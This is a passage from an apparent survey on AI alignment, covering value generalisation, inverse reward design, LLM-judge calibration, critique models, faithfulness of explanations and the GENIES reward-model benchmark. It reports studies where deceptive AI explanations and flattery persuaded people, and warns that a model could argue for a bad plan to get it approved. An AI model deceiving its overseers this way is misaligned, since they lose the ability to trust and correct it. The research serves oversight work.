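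The 90% in this example comes entirely from the prior, so it is hard to justify. A more cautious approach is to ignore the probabilities and choose the action with the smallest worst-case penalty across the rules on the list. The model would then refer both X-rays to a radiologist, because the penalty for doing so is never more than 2. If no radiologist were available, it would label both "collapsed", risking a false alarm rather than a missed collapse.

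This policy gives unlikely rules a lot of influence. If the probability of the drain rule fell to one in a million, the expected loss from labelling the second X-ray "collapsed" would be 0.00001, but the cautious model would still ask a person. If the list of rules is long enough, almost any answer will conflict with at least one of them, and the model will ask about nearly everything. The developer therefore has to decide which rules are too implausible to keep, which again requires a prior.

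An agent may also have to act before anyone answers. It can then hedge by pursuing both of its candidate goals, as the CoinRun agent did. This makes sense when a single plan can serve both goals. When progress on one would ruin the other, the agent should wait for the answer if waiting is safe.

### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of caution to a reward written by a designer. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She expects the robot to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward doesn't mention lava. A robot that follows the reward literally may drive into lava.

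Their proposal is to treat the stated reward as evidence about what Alice wanted in the setting she had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in that setting, as judged by what they truly want. A list of weights w says how good or bad each feature is, such as a square of grass, and the reward for a route is w · φ, where φ counts the features along it. If Alice writes the weights w̃ for the training setting M̃, the probability that her true weights are w is:

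P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the routes the robot would take in training if it followed w̃. P(w) is the prior, and β measures how reliably Alice writes good rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ̃) over all the rewards she could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops weights from seeming probable merely because they score every route highly.

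Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards. One leads the robot over dirt, and the other leads it across five squares of grass on an otherwise equally good route. She writes the first. With β = 1, she would choose it 99.3% of the time if each square of grass had a true weight of −1, and 50% of the time if she didn't care about grass. If both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she dislikes grass rises from 50% to 67%.

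Neither training route contains lava, so the weight on lava could be −100, 0 or +100 without changing anything in the formula except the prior. The robot therefore learns something about grass but stays as uncertain about lava as it was before, because Alice's reward gives no evidence about it. It then plans cautiously, avoiding routes that would be terrible under some of the plausible rewards.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robots had a separate detector for lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the stated reward literally often entered it.

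A second version resembles the chest-drain problem. Two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot couldn't tell from the training reward which sensor to trust, so it headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

In the hardest versions, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava well when the team fitted the stated reward directly to these numbers. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target. A robot's uncertainty about the reward helps less if an earlier step has already put something unfamiliar into a familiar category.

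A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as "a giant pot of gold". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to solving this. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and it assumes the designer's mistakes are random. The team generated the stated rewards itself, so the experiments don't show how well that assumption describes real designers.

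### Armstrong's account of value generalisation

A robot can avoid lava without deciding what lava is, but many human concepts have to be extended to new cases before anyone can act on them. Someone who wants to prevent suffering may have to decide whether a new kind of digital mind can suffer. *Value generalisation* is Stuart Armstrong's term for the ability to carry goals over well when model splintering breaks the concepts that defined them.

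In *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026), Armstrong argues that most familiar alignment failures are failures of this ability. A system trying hard to achieve a goal will search for odd cases where it can score highly, and in those cases the score often no longer matches what people meant. One of his examples is an AI indifferent to being switched off. It wouldn't resist anyone who pressed the off-button, but it might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin.

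Armstrong describes how people handle a case that their concepts don't fit:

1. They notice that the case doesn't fit.
2. They pick the concepts that matter, or form a new one.
3. They weigh those concepts and reach a verdict.

He thinks ordinary classifiers fail at the first step. He thinks language models are good at the third but depend too much on the concepts in the description they receive. People go back to the first step even mid-argument, for example by asking whether a term applies.

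The first step would be valuable alone, since a model could then stop or ask a person. The second would help it ask a useful question. The model has to summarise what a plan would do, because a full list of where every atom will end up would be accurate but meaningless to the person deciding. Choosing what to include is itself a judgement about what matters, such as whether to mention the plan's effects on insects.

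Armstrong tried an informal test based on the story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. In the version Armstrong gave Claude 5 Fable, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude replied that the fellow was human. It recognised the resemblance to the Plato story and said the listener should have fetched a plucked bird, but it didn't consider that he might already be holding one.

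This is one reply to one prompt, with no human answers for comparison. Armstrong made the wording misleading on purpose, and many people would probably have assumed that the "fellow" was a person. A commenter objected that anyone at the scene would have seen the chicken, while the model was given only a few words. Armstrong accepted that a system trained to describe scenes could solve this case, but he expected it to fail in others, as he thinks self-driving cars do in new situations.

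Other commenters questioned the wider claim that current systems lack this ability. One argued that language models generalise less well than people, but that the gap is smaller than many critics think. Another asked how anyone would verify that an AI's actions met its moral goals. Armstrong answered that a good theory of generalisation would let developers test this and partly prove it. He has not published the details of his method, so others can't yet assess his answer.

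Armstrong also says that language models can't infer far beyond their training data. This is hard to maintain as a general claim in late 2026, after AI systems have settled several famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. His claim about values is harder to refute this way, because a proof can be checked and there is no similar check on how far to extend a concept like suffering. The alignment-training experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on the claim about values. Armstrong's research programme doesn't depend on that claim, since he thinks the work would be more urgent if models were already acquiring the ability he says they lack.

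### Extending labels one step at a time

A cautious model might extend its labels a little at a time instead of asking a person about every new kind of case. *Implications of automated ontology identification* examines what would follow if this always worked. It considers a hypothetical training method that starts from a set of easy cases, which people can label perfectly, and produces a labeller with two guarantees. The labeller never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes". It also answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

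The first guarantee means that the new "yes" must be correct, so the developer can add that case to the easy set and train again. The next labeller will then add at least one more. If the method can always do this, the process can continue until it covers every case. A small set of answers to simple factual questions would eventually determine the answers to all the strange ones, including those where the concepts have splintered.

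The essay argues that this is implausible, because people extend their concepts according to what they care about. In one of its examples, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots, and then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a valid licence. The organisers could reasonably have classified this pilot in several ways, depending on whether they cared more about the law or about safety. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* makes the same argument about the diamond vault. Answers to questions like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" leave out people's values, so they can't determine how people would extend the concepts involved.

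A labeller that stops and asks a person about unfamiliar cases would still need some of this information. It would have to keep answering when a robot turns a dog around but stop when a robot turns the dog into its mirror image, and the difference between these cases depends on what people want for the dog.

The essay does not prove that such a labeller is impossible, and its commenters found several gaps in the argument. One is that a labeller can keep extending to new cases forever without ever covering them all. Suppose a labeller can tell whether an essay of up to 100,000 characters is about astrology. It can also handle a 100,001-character essay that ends in a blank space by deleting the space, then one with two extra spaces, and so on. Each step adds new cases, but the labeller never learns to read a longer essay. A stronger guarantee would avoid this. For example, if each round settled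 10% of the remaining cases, about 0.5% would be left after 50 rounds.

The guarantee of perfect safety is even harder to meet. If each added label had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake would reach 63% after 1,000 additions, and later labellers would train on those mistakes. Several commenters pointed out that a model learns nothing new about people by labelling cases for itself. The essay's defenders replied that the original labels might already contain enough information, and that the later steps only work out what follows from it. One commenter suggested making labels less certain the further they are from the original ones. This removes the paradox, because the model no longer treats its own guesses as equal to human answers.

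The argument therefore gives good reason to doubt any method claimed to be always right and always able to extend its answers to more unfamiliar cases. It doesn't rule out a cautious labeller that extends its answers to some unfamiliar cases and refuses to answer beyond them. An agent guarding the diamond could also avoid many strange cases by choosing plans that leave the diamond clearly safe.

At the paragliding event, a labeller could notice that experience and a licence had always gone together among the earlier pilots, and refer anyone with only one of them to the organisers. This approach uses the disagreement signal again. The commenter who suggested it acknowledged that the labeller would need to know that experience is a more plausible criterion than, say, being called Sarah.

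### How well models predict their disagreements with people

All of this depends on a model estimating probabilities reasonably well. Several recent studies found that asking a language model how confident it is, the obvious method, gives poor estimates.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by asking them to pick the better of two answers and state their confidence. Most were overconfident. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from about 12 percentage points for the best models to 74 for the worst. GPT-4o was right about half the time and had a gap of 39 points. One answer in each pair was objectively correct, so the study measured errors of fact and reasoning rather than differences from human opinion.

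*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) used AUC to measure how well different signals separated model judgements that matched human preferences from those that didn't. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.45 and 0.50, no better than guessing. The internal probability a model gave its choice scored between 0.66 and 0.80. The best signal came from showing the model each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the two probabilities, which scored between 0.69 and 0.82. Averaging correctly gives low confidence when a model tends to pick whichever answer comes first. The four models were fairly old open ones, and developers can't calculate this signal without access to a model's probabilities.

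Badshah and colleagues also calculated when a model should decline to judge. For a target error rate of 10%, they chose the lowest confidence threshold at which the model made at least 10 × (errors + 1) judgements on a set of human-labelled comparisons. For example, it could make nine errors if it judged at least 100 pairs. On held-out comparisons, the error rate stayed just below 10%. The weakest model judged only 25% of the pairs on one benchmark, while a stronger model judged 98% on another. The guarantee on the error rate holds only when new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar cases, where a developer needs it most.

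A model may be uncertain about a label because it cannot predict what people think or because it predicts that they disagree, and these cases call for different responses. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked gpt-5.6-terra to predict how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs. The model's predictions were about three times as far off as sampling error alone would explain, but its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100.

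In a test with simulated three-sided dice, the model was 91% confident on average in its prediction of 100 rolls when it had no information about a die. When a description gave the biases almost exactly, its predictions were nearly perfect, but its confidence was only 15%.

Lail then estimated the two kinds of uncertainty separately and asked people to label the cases where the model's lack of knowledge seemed greatest. For the same number of human labels, this removed 83% more error than choosing the cases with the most total uncertainty, which include many where people simply disagree. But choosing the cases with the fewest existing labels worked about as well, so the sentence experiment doesn't yet show that a developer needs the more complex method.

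Other studies disagree about whether models are less certain when people are divided. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that they were, in a test where models could answer "hard to say". *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) found that all four models it tested, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the spread of human answers less well as people disagreed more. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that models that agreed with people more often on moral dilemmas were not necessarily better at predicting the share of people who chose each option.

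A model's stated confidence sometimes indicates whether people would agree with its judgement. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a model judged which of two stories was more similar to a third. It agreed with people 92.8% of the time when it gave the highest confidence score, and about as often as expected by chance when it gave a low one. After checking such scores on the same task, a developer could reasonably use them to choose which comparisons to send to people.

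There is less evidence about what happens when the cases change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether answers were harmful with human labels, across different kinds of attack, chatbots and topics. The models separated harmful answers from harmless ones poorly across the attacks, and their accuracy varied with the topic. A developer who had set a threshold using ordinary conversations would have had little reason to trust it on these answers.

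## Explaining why a model's choice is bad

When a model refers a case to a person, a score alone does little to help them decide it. A score of −6 shows that the model rates a plan poorly, but not why. If the model's rule consists of reasons, the model can also identify the consequence that counted against the plan. The person can then check whether that consequence is real and whether it matters.

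### Two plans for a care home

Suppose a care home is considering two plans to prevent residents from falling at night. One puts a call button beside every bed and adds a night nurse. The other gives restless residents a sedative at bedtime. A model has learned four weights, one for each feature of a plan, from people's comparisons of earlier plans. It scores a plan by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Every feature is a monthly change from the present, so doing nothing scores 0.

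| Feature | Weight | Call buttons | Sedatives | Effect on the call-button plan's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls prevented | +2 | 5 | 6 | −2 |
| Extra cost, in thousands of dollars | −1 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Extra residents on sedatives | −2 | 0 | 4 | +8 |
| Extra calls to night staff, in hundreds | −3 | 4 | 0 | −12 |
| Total score | | −6 | 3 | **−9** |

The last column multiplies each weight by the difference between the two plans. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this kind of breakdown a *reward difference explanation*. It also describes a shorter form, the *minimal sufficient explanation*, which keeps the smallest set of reasons that outweighs all the reasons on the other side. Here the calls (12) alone outweigh the sedatives (8), so the model can output this explanation: "The call-button plan is worse because it would bring 400 extra calls a month to night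 staff."

A nurse reads this and rejects the reason. Under the earlier plans, calls went up when residents were frightened or in pain, so people disliked those plans and the model learned to count calls as bad. Under the call-button plan, calls go up because residents can ask for help instead of getting out of bed alone, which is how the plan prevents falls. The developer removes calls from the rule. The call-button plan now scores 6 and the sedative plan 3, and the explanation becomes, "The sedative plan is worse because it would put four more residents on sedatives."

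With only the two totals, the nurse could have said the ranking was wrong, but the developer wouldn't have known which weight to change. Changing the weight on sedatives from −2 to −5 would also have put the call-button plan ahead, by the same three points. But that plan would still have scored −6, so the model would have ranked doing nothing above installing the buttons.

A careful developer would replace the feature with a direct measure of distress rather than just delete it, because calls sometimes do mean distress. The other weights also need refitting, because they were trained to work alongside the weight on calls.

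This example is easy because the score is a sum of four named parts. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) report two user studies in which such breakdowns helped people identify an agent's priorities. Most reward models are large networks with no named parts. For those, *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) proposes explaining a high score by pointing to similar comparisons in the training data. The paper acknowledges that the nearest comparison may be too different to explain the score, and that several combinations of comparisons may explain it equally well.

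### Critiques that point to a missed fault

Language models can also explain why a choice is bad, which is especially useful when people would otherwise approve it because they can't see the problem. In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a user wants code that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's location starts with those characters, so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir-old". A reviewer might never notice this because the check looks right, but can confirm the problem in seconds once a critique points it out.

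OpenAI had started testing this kind of help two years earlier. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to criticise summaries. People then looked for faults in summaries, and those shown eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more faults than those working alone.

To check whether people reported more faults only because they accepted bad critiques, the team had writers plant a flaw in some summaries and record what it was. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers judged a similar share of reported faults to be valid in both cases, 71% with critiques and 73% without. But the models seemed to recognise some flawed summaries without being able to say what the flaw was, and the team found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

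McAleese and colleagues then trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code. For most of its training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one, so the team could check critiques against a known bug. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem. About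 three quarters of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

CriticGPT also invented bugs, much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a real bug but also more likely to include a false one. Contractors who started from its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented or trivial faults than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments and rarely added new ones, so they probably helped mainly by removing false alarms. The team did not train a chatbot on the improved reviews, so the study doesn't show that better critiques lead to better code.

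### Current models as critics

More recent models can detect subtle faults in long technical documents, but they often misjudge how much a fault matters. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and planted one flaw in a copy of each. For example, the altered design might tune one method more than the method it is compared with. The typical edit changed about 2% of the text.

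A model got a pair right only if it chose the original design in both orders, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs right. But a real reviewer usually sees one design, with no near-identical copy to draw attention to the flaw. When models scored each design separately on a sample of 1,000 pairs, Opus 5 gave the original a higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team had made the test harder by removing pairs that were easy for a panel of models. A check by people with graduate training suggested that about 14% of the pairs had no clear and serious flaw.

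Models that chose the flawed design had often noticed the flaw. For example, one design left failed runs out of its success rate. A model called this "a red flag" when it read the original first, but praised it when it read the original second. Other responses excused a flaw as standard practice or treated extra detail as a sign of rigour. Giving models a separate review of each design, with the faults sorted by severity, improved their choices.

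A list of faults therefore isn't enough to support a judgement. In the care-home table, the nurse could see which features the model had used and how much each one counted, whereas a written critique usually leaves out how much each fault counts.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The main objection to written explanations is that they can sound right without giving the model's actual reason for its judgement. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a convincing explanation can hide this mismatch. How much the mismatch matters depends on what the explanation is for. A reviewer checking whether code is safe needs the reported bug to exist, whether or not it influenced the critic's verdict. But a developer who wants to correct a rule needs the model's actual reason. If the care-home model had marked the plan down for its cost while its explanation cited the calls, removing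 the calls from the rule would not have fixed the problem.

In imitative generalisation, Beth Barnes proposed that a reason should count only if people can use it to predict the labels. This excludes empty explanations but not shortcuts. A shortcut such as "People dislike plans that increase calls" would have predicted people's choices among the earlier care-home plans very well. The requirement also tests a reason against human labels, and another model trained on those labels could be using a different reason. To learn whether a reason explains a model's judgement, a developer has to test whether it predicts what that model does when the case changes.

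Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this kind of test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would say about a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The team measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

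gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Over 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations cut errors in predicting a model's next answer by 11% to 37%, depending on the model. For comparison, raising accuracy from 80% to 85% would cut errors by 25%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those another model wrote for the same answer. This is good evidence that the explanations contain some information about how models decide. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong.

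GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading explanations in a dilemma about a car. Going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model went straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and women, it swerved, although by its stated principle it should have gone straight again.

The same approach can explain mistakes that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the names of two inputs in a small piece of code led Google's Gemma 3 model to misreport the range of numbers the code would produce. The model made this error in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were called "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when the team renamed them "a" and "b".

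Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether three tools that describe a model's internal activity could help another model predict the effects of such changes. None improved its predictions. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. For now, a developer who doubts a stated reason will probably learn more by changing the feature and running the model again. In the care home, that would mean lowering the number of calls and checking whether the score rises.

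### When explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation can reflect the model's computation and still not help its reader. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, asked people to check claims about confidentiality agreements under time pressure. Participants could see a model's answer and its confidence. One group also saw the words that had most influenced the model, highlighted in the agreement, and another saw the three training examples that had influenced it most. The study collected 1,108 judgements, including some from simpler versions of the task.

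| What people could see | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| The same, with highlighted words | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| The same, with influential training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% |

Neither kind of explanation meaningfully improved people's decisions. In all three groups, people scored about 10 F1 points below the model alone. The last column shows no sign that explanations helped people catch the model's mistakes, though it covers few cases because the model was usually right. In a follow-up that used only cases the model had got wrong, some participants said the highlights helped them find the relevant passage. The model had apparently found the right evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and highlights can't show that kind of error.

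Written explanations worked much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. People answered 72.5% correctly when they saw a language model's explanation with its answer, and 48.5% when they saw only the answer. They also avoided 47.5% of the model's mistakes with the explanation, compared with 27.5% without it. This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation.

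An experiment at Google DeepMind also suggests that people benefit most from material they can check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people fact-check sentences written by Gemini. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The team then compared nine ways of showing people the AI's work. Search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised people's accuracy to 73.3%. No other version significantly improved it.

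When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but worse than people with no help on those it had got wrong. By a later round, when people had gained experience, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help. A developer who introduces an assistant therefore needs to keep checking whether it still helps.

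### Explanations that persuade people of something false

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people may always defer to an assistant that gives a persuasive explanation with its answer, and so add nothing to the oversight. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations did make people rely more on a model's predictions, without making their decisions more accurate on average.

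In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to science and mathematics questions that were too hard for them to solve themselves. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people. The figures are calculated from the accuracy and recall that the study reports.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
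|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's reasoning before it answered | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument and the full reasoning made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, while the summary barely changed it. Each figure is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of six points could easily be chance.

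Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier study, *Confirmation bias*. They had 192 people answer questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from GPT-3.5. The participants knew the model was usually right. Their accuracy rose from about 56% before the conversation to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's answers. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand made people more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

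Models can also give deceptive explanations. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines before and after GPT-3 told them whether each was true. Some people received only a false verdict, while others also received an explanation for it. The deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in misinformation. This is a serious problem for using a model's critiques to oversee the same model, since the model could argue convincingly for a bad plan to get it approved.

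Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people learned which assistants to distrust only when they were shown the right answers. Participants discussed five reasoning questions in turn with an assistant. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted consistently accurate assistants 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong assistants persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate ones 38%. Flattering the participant was the strategy most associated with success.

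People who rate chatbot answers rarely get such feedback. A developer could provide some by mixing in answers with planted faults and telling the raters afterwards whether the critic was right. This works for bugs and factual errors, but it is harder for a judgement like the nurse's, where the correct answer depends on what people would think once they understood the consequences.

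## Testing whether the model will match people in unfamiliar cases

A model may learn a shortcut even if its developer trains it on people's reasons, writes a spec for it and adds a critic. Developers ordinarily check accuracy on held-back cases from the training source, but a model that has learned the wrong rule scores high on those. A useful test has to include cases that such a model would get wrong.

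### How an average hides the failure

Suppose a second hospital takes some chest X-rays before treatment and others after the lung has healed but while the drain is still in. A radiologist labels 1,000 of them. One model follows the drain rule exactly. Another looks at the lung, whose edge can be hard to see, and labels 90% of each kind of X-ray correctly.

| Lung | Drain in picture | X-rays | Drain model correct | Lung model correct |
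|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Yes | 300 | 300 | 270 |
| Normal | No | 640 | 640 | 576 |
| Collapsed | No | 40 | 0 | 36 |
| Normal | Yes | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | | 1,000 | **940** | **900** |

The drain model has a higher average score than the lung model, 94% against 90%. But on the 60 X-rays where the lung and the drain point to different labels, the drain model gets none right, while the lung model gets 54 right. A developer who chose by the average would install the model that misses every untreated collapse. The developer should score each row separately and pay most attention to the row with the lowest score.

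The test needs both kinds of exception, because a model that labelled every X-ray "collapsed" would get all 40 in the third row right and make mistakes only on the healthy lungs.

Sixty exceptions are more than enough to tell these two models apart, but far too few to show that a model rarely fails. Even with 300 exceptions, a model that fails on 1% of such cases has about a 5% chance of getting them all right.

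### Building a test that could fail

If the developer suspects that a model relies on a shortcut, the simplest test uses cases where the shortcut and the real reason lead to different answers. Hwang and colleagues made such cases by swapping the colours of their cubes. To test whether a reward model favours length, the developer can write short, correct answers and long, wrong ones. Real cases of this kind are better than edited ones when the developer can find them, because editing an X-ray, for example, may leave traces that affect the model's answer.

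Nobody can list every shortcut in advance, so the developer should also hold out whole domains. If the test set is a random fifth of one hospital's X-rays, it shares a scanner and staff habits with the training set. Holding out every X-ray from a hospital avoids that. Holding out several hospitals is better still, since results on 200 X-rays from each of three will usually predict performance at a fourth better than results on 600 from one. The domains must also really differ, unlike the several that Calderon and colleagues took from Reddit.

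People then need to label the new cases, because a rule inferred from old labels may be wrong in the new domain, as Movva and colleagues found with flippant jokes. The labellers shouldn't see the model's answer first, because it could sway them. Several people should label each case independently so that the developer can measure how often they agree.

Before relying on the test, the developer should try it on models whose behaviour is known. A model built to use the shortcut should fail, and one trained on some labels from the new domain should do well. If the second model does badly, the task may be too hard, or the labels too inconsistent, for the test to show anything about the rule. Simple baselines, such as the randomly jumping agent in CoinRun, are useful for the same reason.

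The test cases also have to stay out of training, since training on similar cases can raise the score without fixing the problem. Choosing the best of twenty versions of a model by their test scores has a similar but milder effect.

### What score to expect when people disagree

A model that matches human labels 80% of the time is doing badly if people agree with one another 98% of the time, and perhaps very well if they agree 75% of the time. The developer therefore needs to measure how often people agree with one another on the same cases.

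That figure isn't a ceiling. Suppose that for every case in a test, 90% of radiologists would give one label and 10% the other. Two radiologists chosen at random agree when both give the common label or both give the rare one:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

A model that always gives the label most radiologists give matches a randomly chosen radiologist 90% of the time, while two radiologists match each other only 82% of the time. A model that only reaches 82% may therefore still make mistakes that most radiologists wouldn't. Its errors could also all fall on the exceptions, so it has to be compared with people row by row as well.

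### GENIES

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, ran a large set of tests like these to find out whether a reward model trained on responses that people can check would also work on responses that people can't check. Nobody can measure that directly, so they used stand-ins, such as training a model on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that people could still mark. They compare this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel.

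They built 69 of these shifts from a training source to a test source. Each example had an instruction, a good response and a bad one, and the reward model had to score the good one higher, so guessing would get 50%. Most shifts changed the subject, difficulty or format, such as from Python programming to American history or from English to Spanish. Others tested whether the model had learned a particular wrong rule. In one, the better response was always shorter in training and always longer in the test. In another, the instruction forbade something but included an offer of $100 for doing it anyway.

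The main model, LLaMA-30B, did well when only the subject changed: after training on Python alone, it picked the better answer to 84% of the history questions. This does not show that it had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction. The same kind of model, trained on ordinary instructions, picked responses that plainly disobeyed the instruction when doing so came with a reward. It also picked responses that repeated common human misconceptions, and accurate answers when the instruction had asked for inaccurate ones.

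To find out what the model had learned instead, Clymer and colleagues compared it with a baseline that had no training on good and bad responses. The baseline picked whichever response the original language model gave a higher probability as text. Across the tests, the reward model made the same choice as this baseline 70% of the time and the correct choice 66% of the time. Its behaviour was therefore closer to preferring text likely to appear on the internet than to preferring responses that follow the instruction.

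The cause is less clear. If the model had learned text probability as an ordinary shortcut, it should have relied on it most when text probability predicted the labels well in the training data, but this relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in pretraining, such as an agreeable persona, may be easier for the reward model to learn, though they call their evidence for this weak.

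They measured each training method by how much it improved on the baseline:

gain = (S − Z) / T

S is accuracy on the test source after training only on the other source, Z is the baseline's accuracy, and T is the accuracy the model can reach with labels from the test source. If S is 70%, Z is 55% and T is 95%, the gain is (70 − 55) / 95, or about 16%. Dividing by T adjusts for tasks the model can't do well even with the right labels.

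The GENIES benchmark consists of 15 varied shifts between training and test cases that ordinary training handled poorly. Standard fine-tuning reached 94% accuracy when the training and test cases came from the same source, but its average gain across the 15 shifts was 4%, out of a possible 48% or so. Mass mean shift, a method that finds a direction in the model's internal features separating good responses from bad, reached 86% on familiar cases and had an average gain of 12%. A developer who compared the two methods on familiar cases, as is usual, would have picked standard fine-tuning, which did worse on unfamiliar ones. Mass mean shift still performed near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts.

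LLaMA-30B is several generations old, so these scores are out of date, but the contrast between the two kinds of shift is still useful. As models grew from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, they improved on changes of subject or difficulty but not, on average, on the tests aimed at particular wrong rules. Results from the 13-billion-parameter model also correlated closely (0.95) with those from the largest one, so a developer may be able to try out such tests on a smaller model to save compute, at least if the two models are similar in size.

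GENIES is also limited to tasks that people can judge, which a newer model wouldn't change. A reward model could therefore get a perfect score by predicting what people would say, as the human simulator from the vault example would. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that methods that work on GENIES may not work where models exceed people. Later benchmarks such as RM-Bench test whether reward models can detect small differences in content regardless of style, but reward-model benchmarks are still needed for tasks that people will be unable to evaluate. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has called for such benchmarks.

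### Comparing reasons as well as choices

When a model explains its choices, a developer can compare its reasons with people's, even on cases where a shortcut leads to the right answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, call their measure of this *rationale consistency*. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who rewarded a judge for matching human critiques.)

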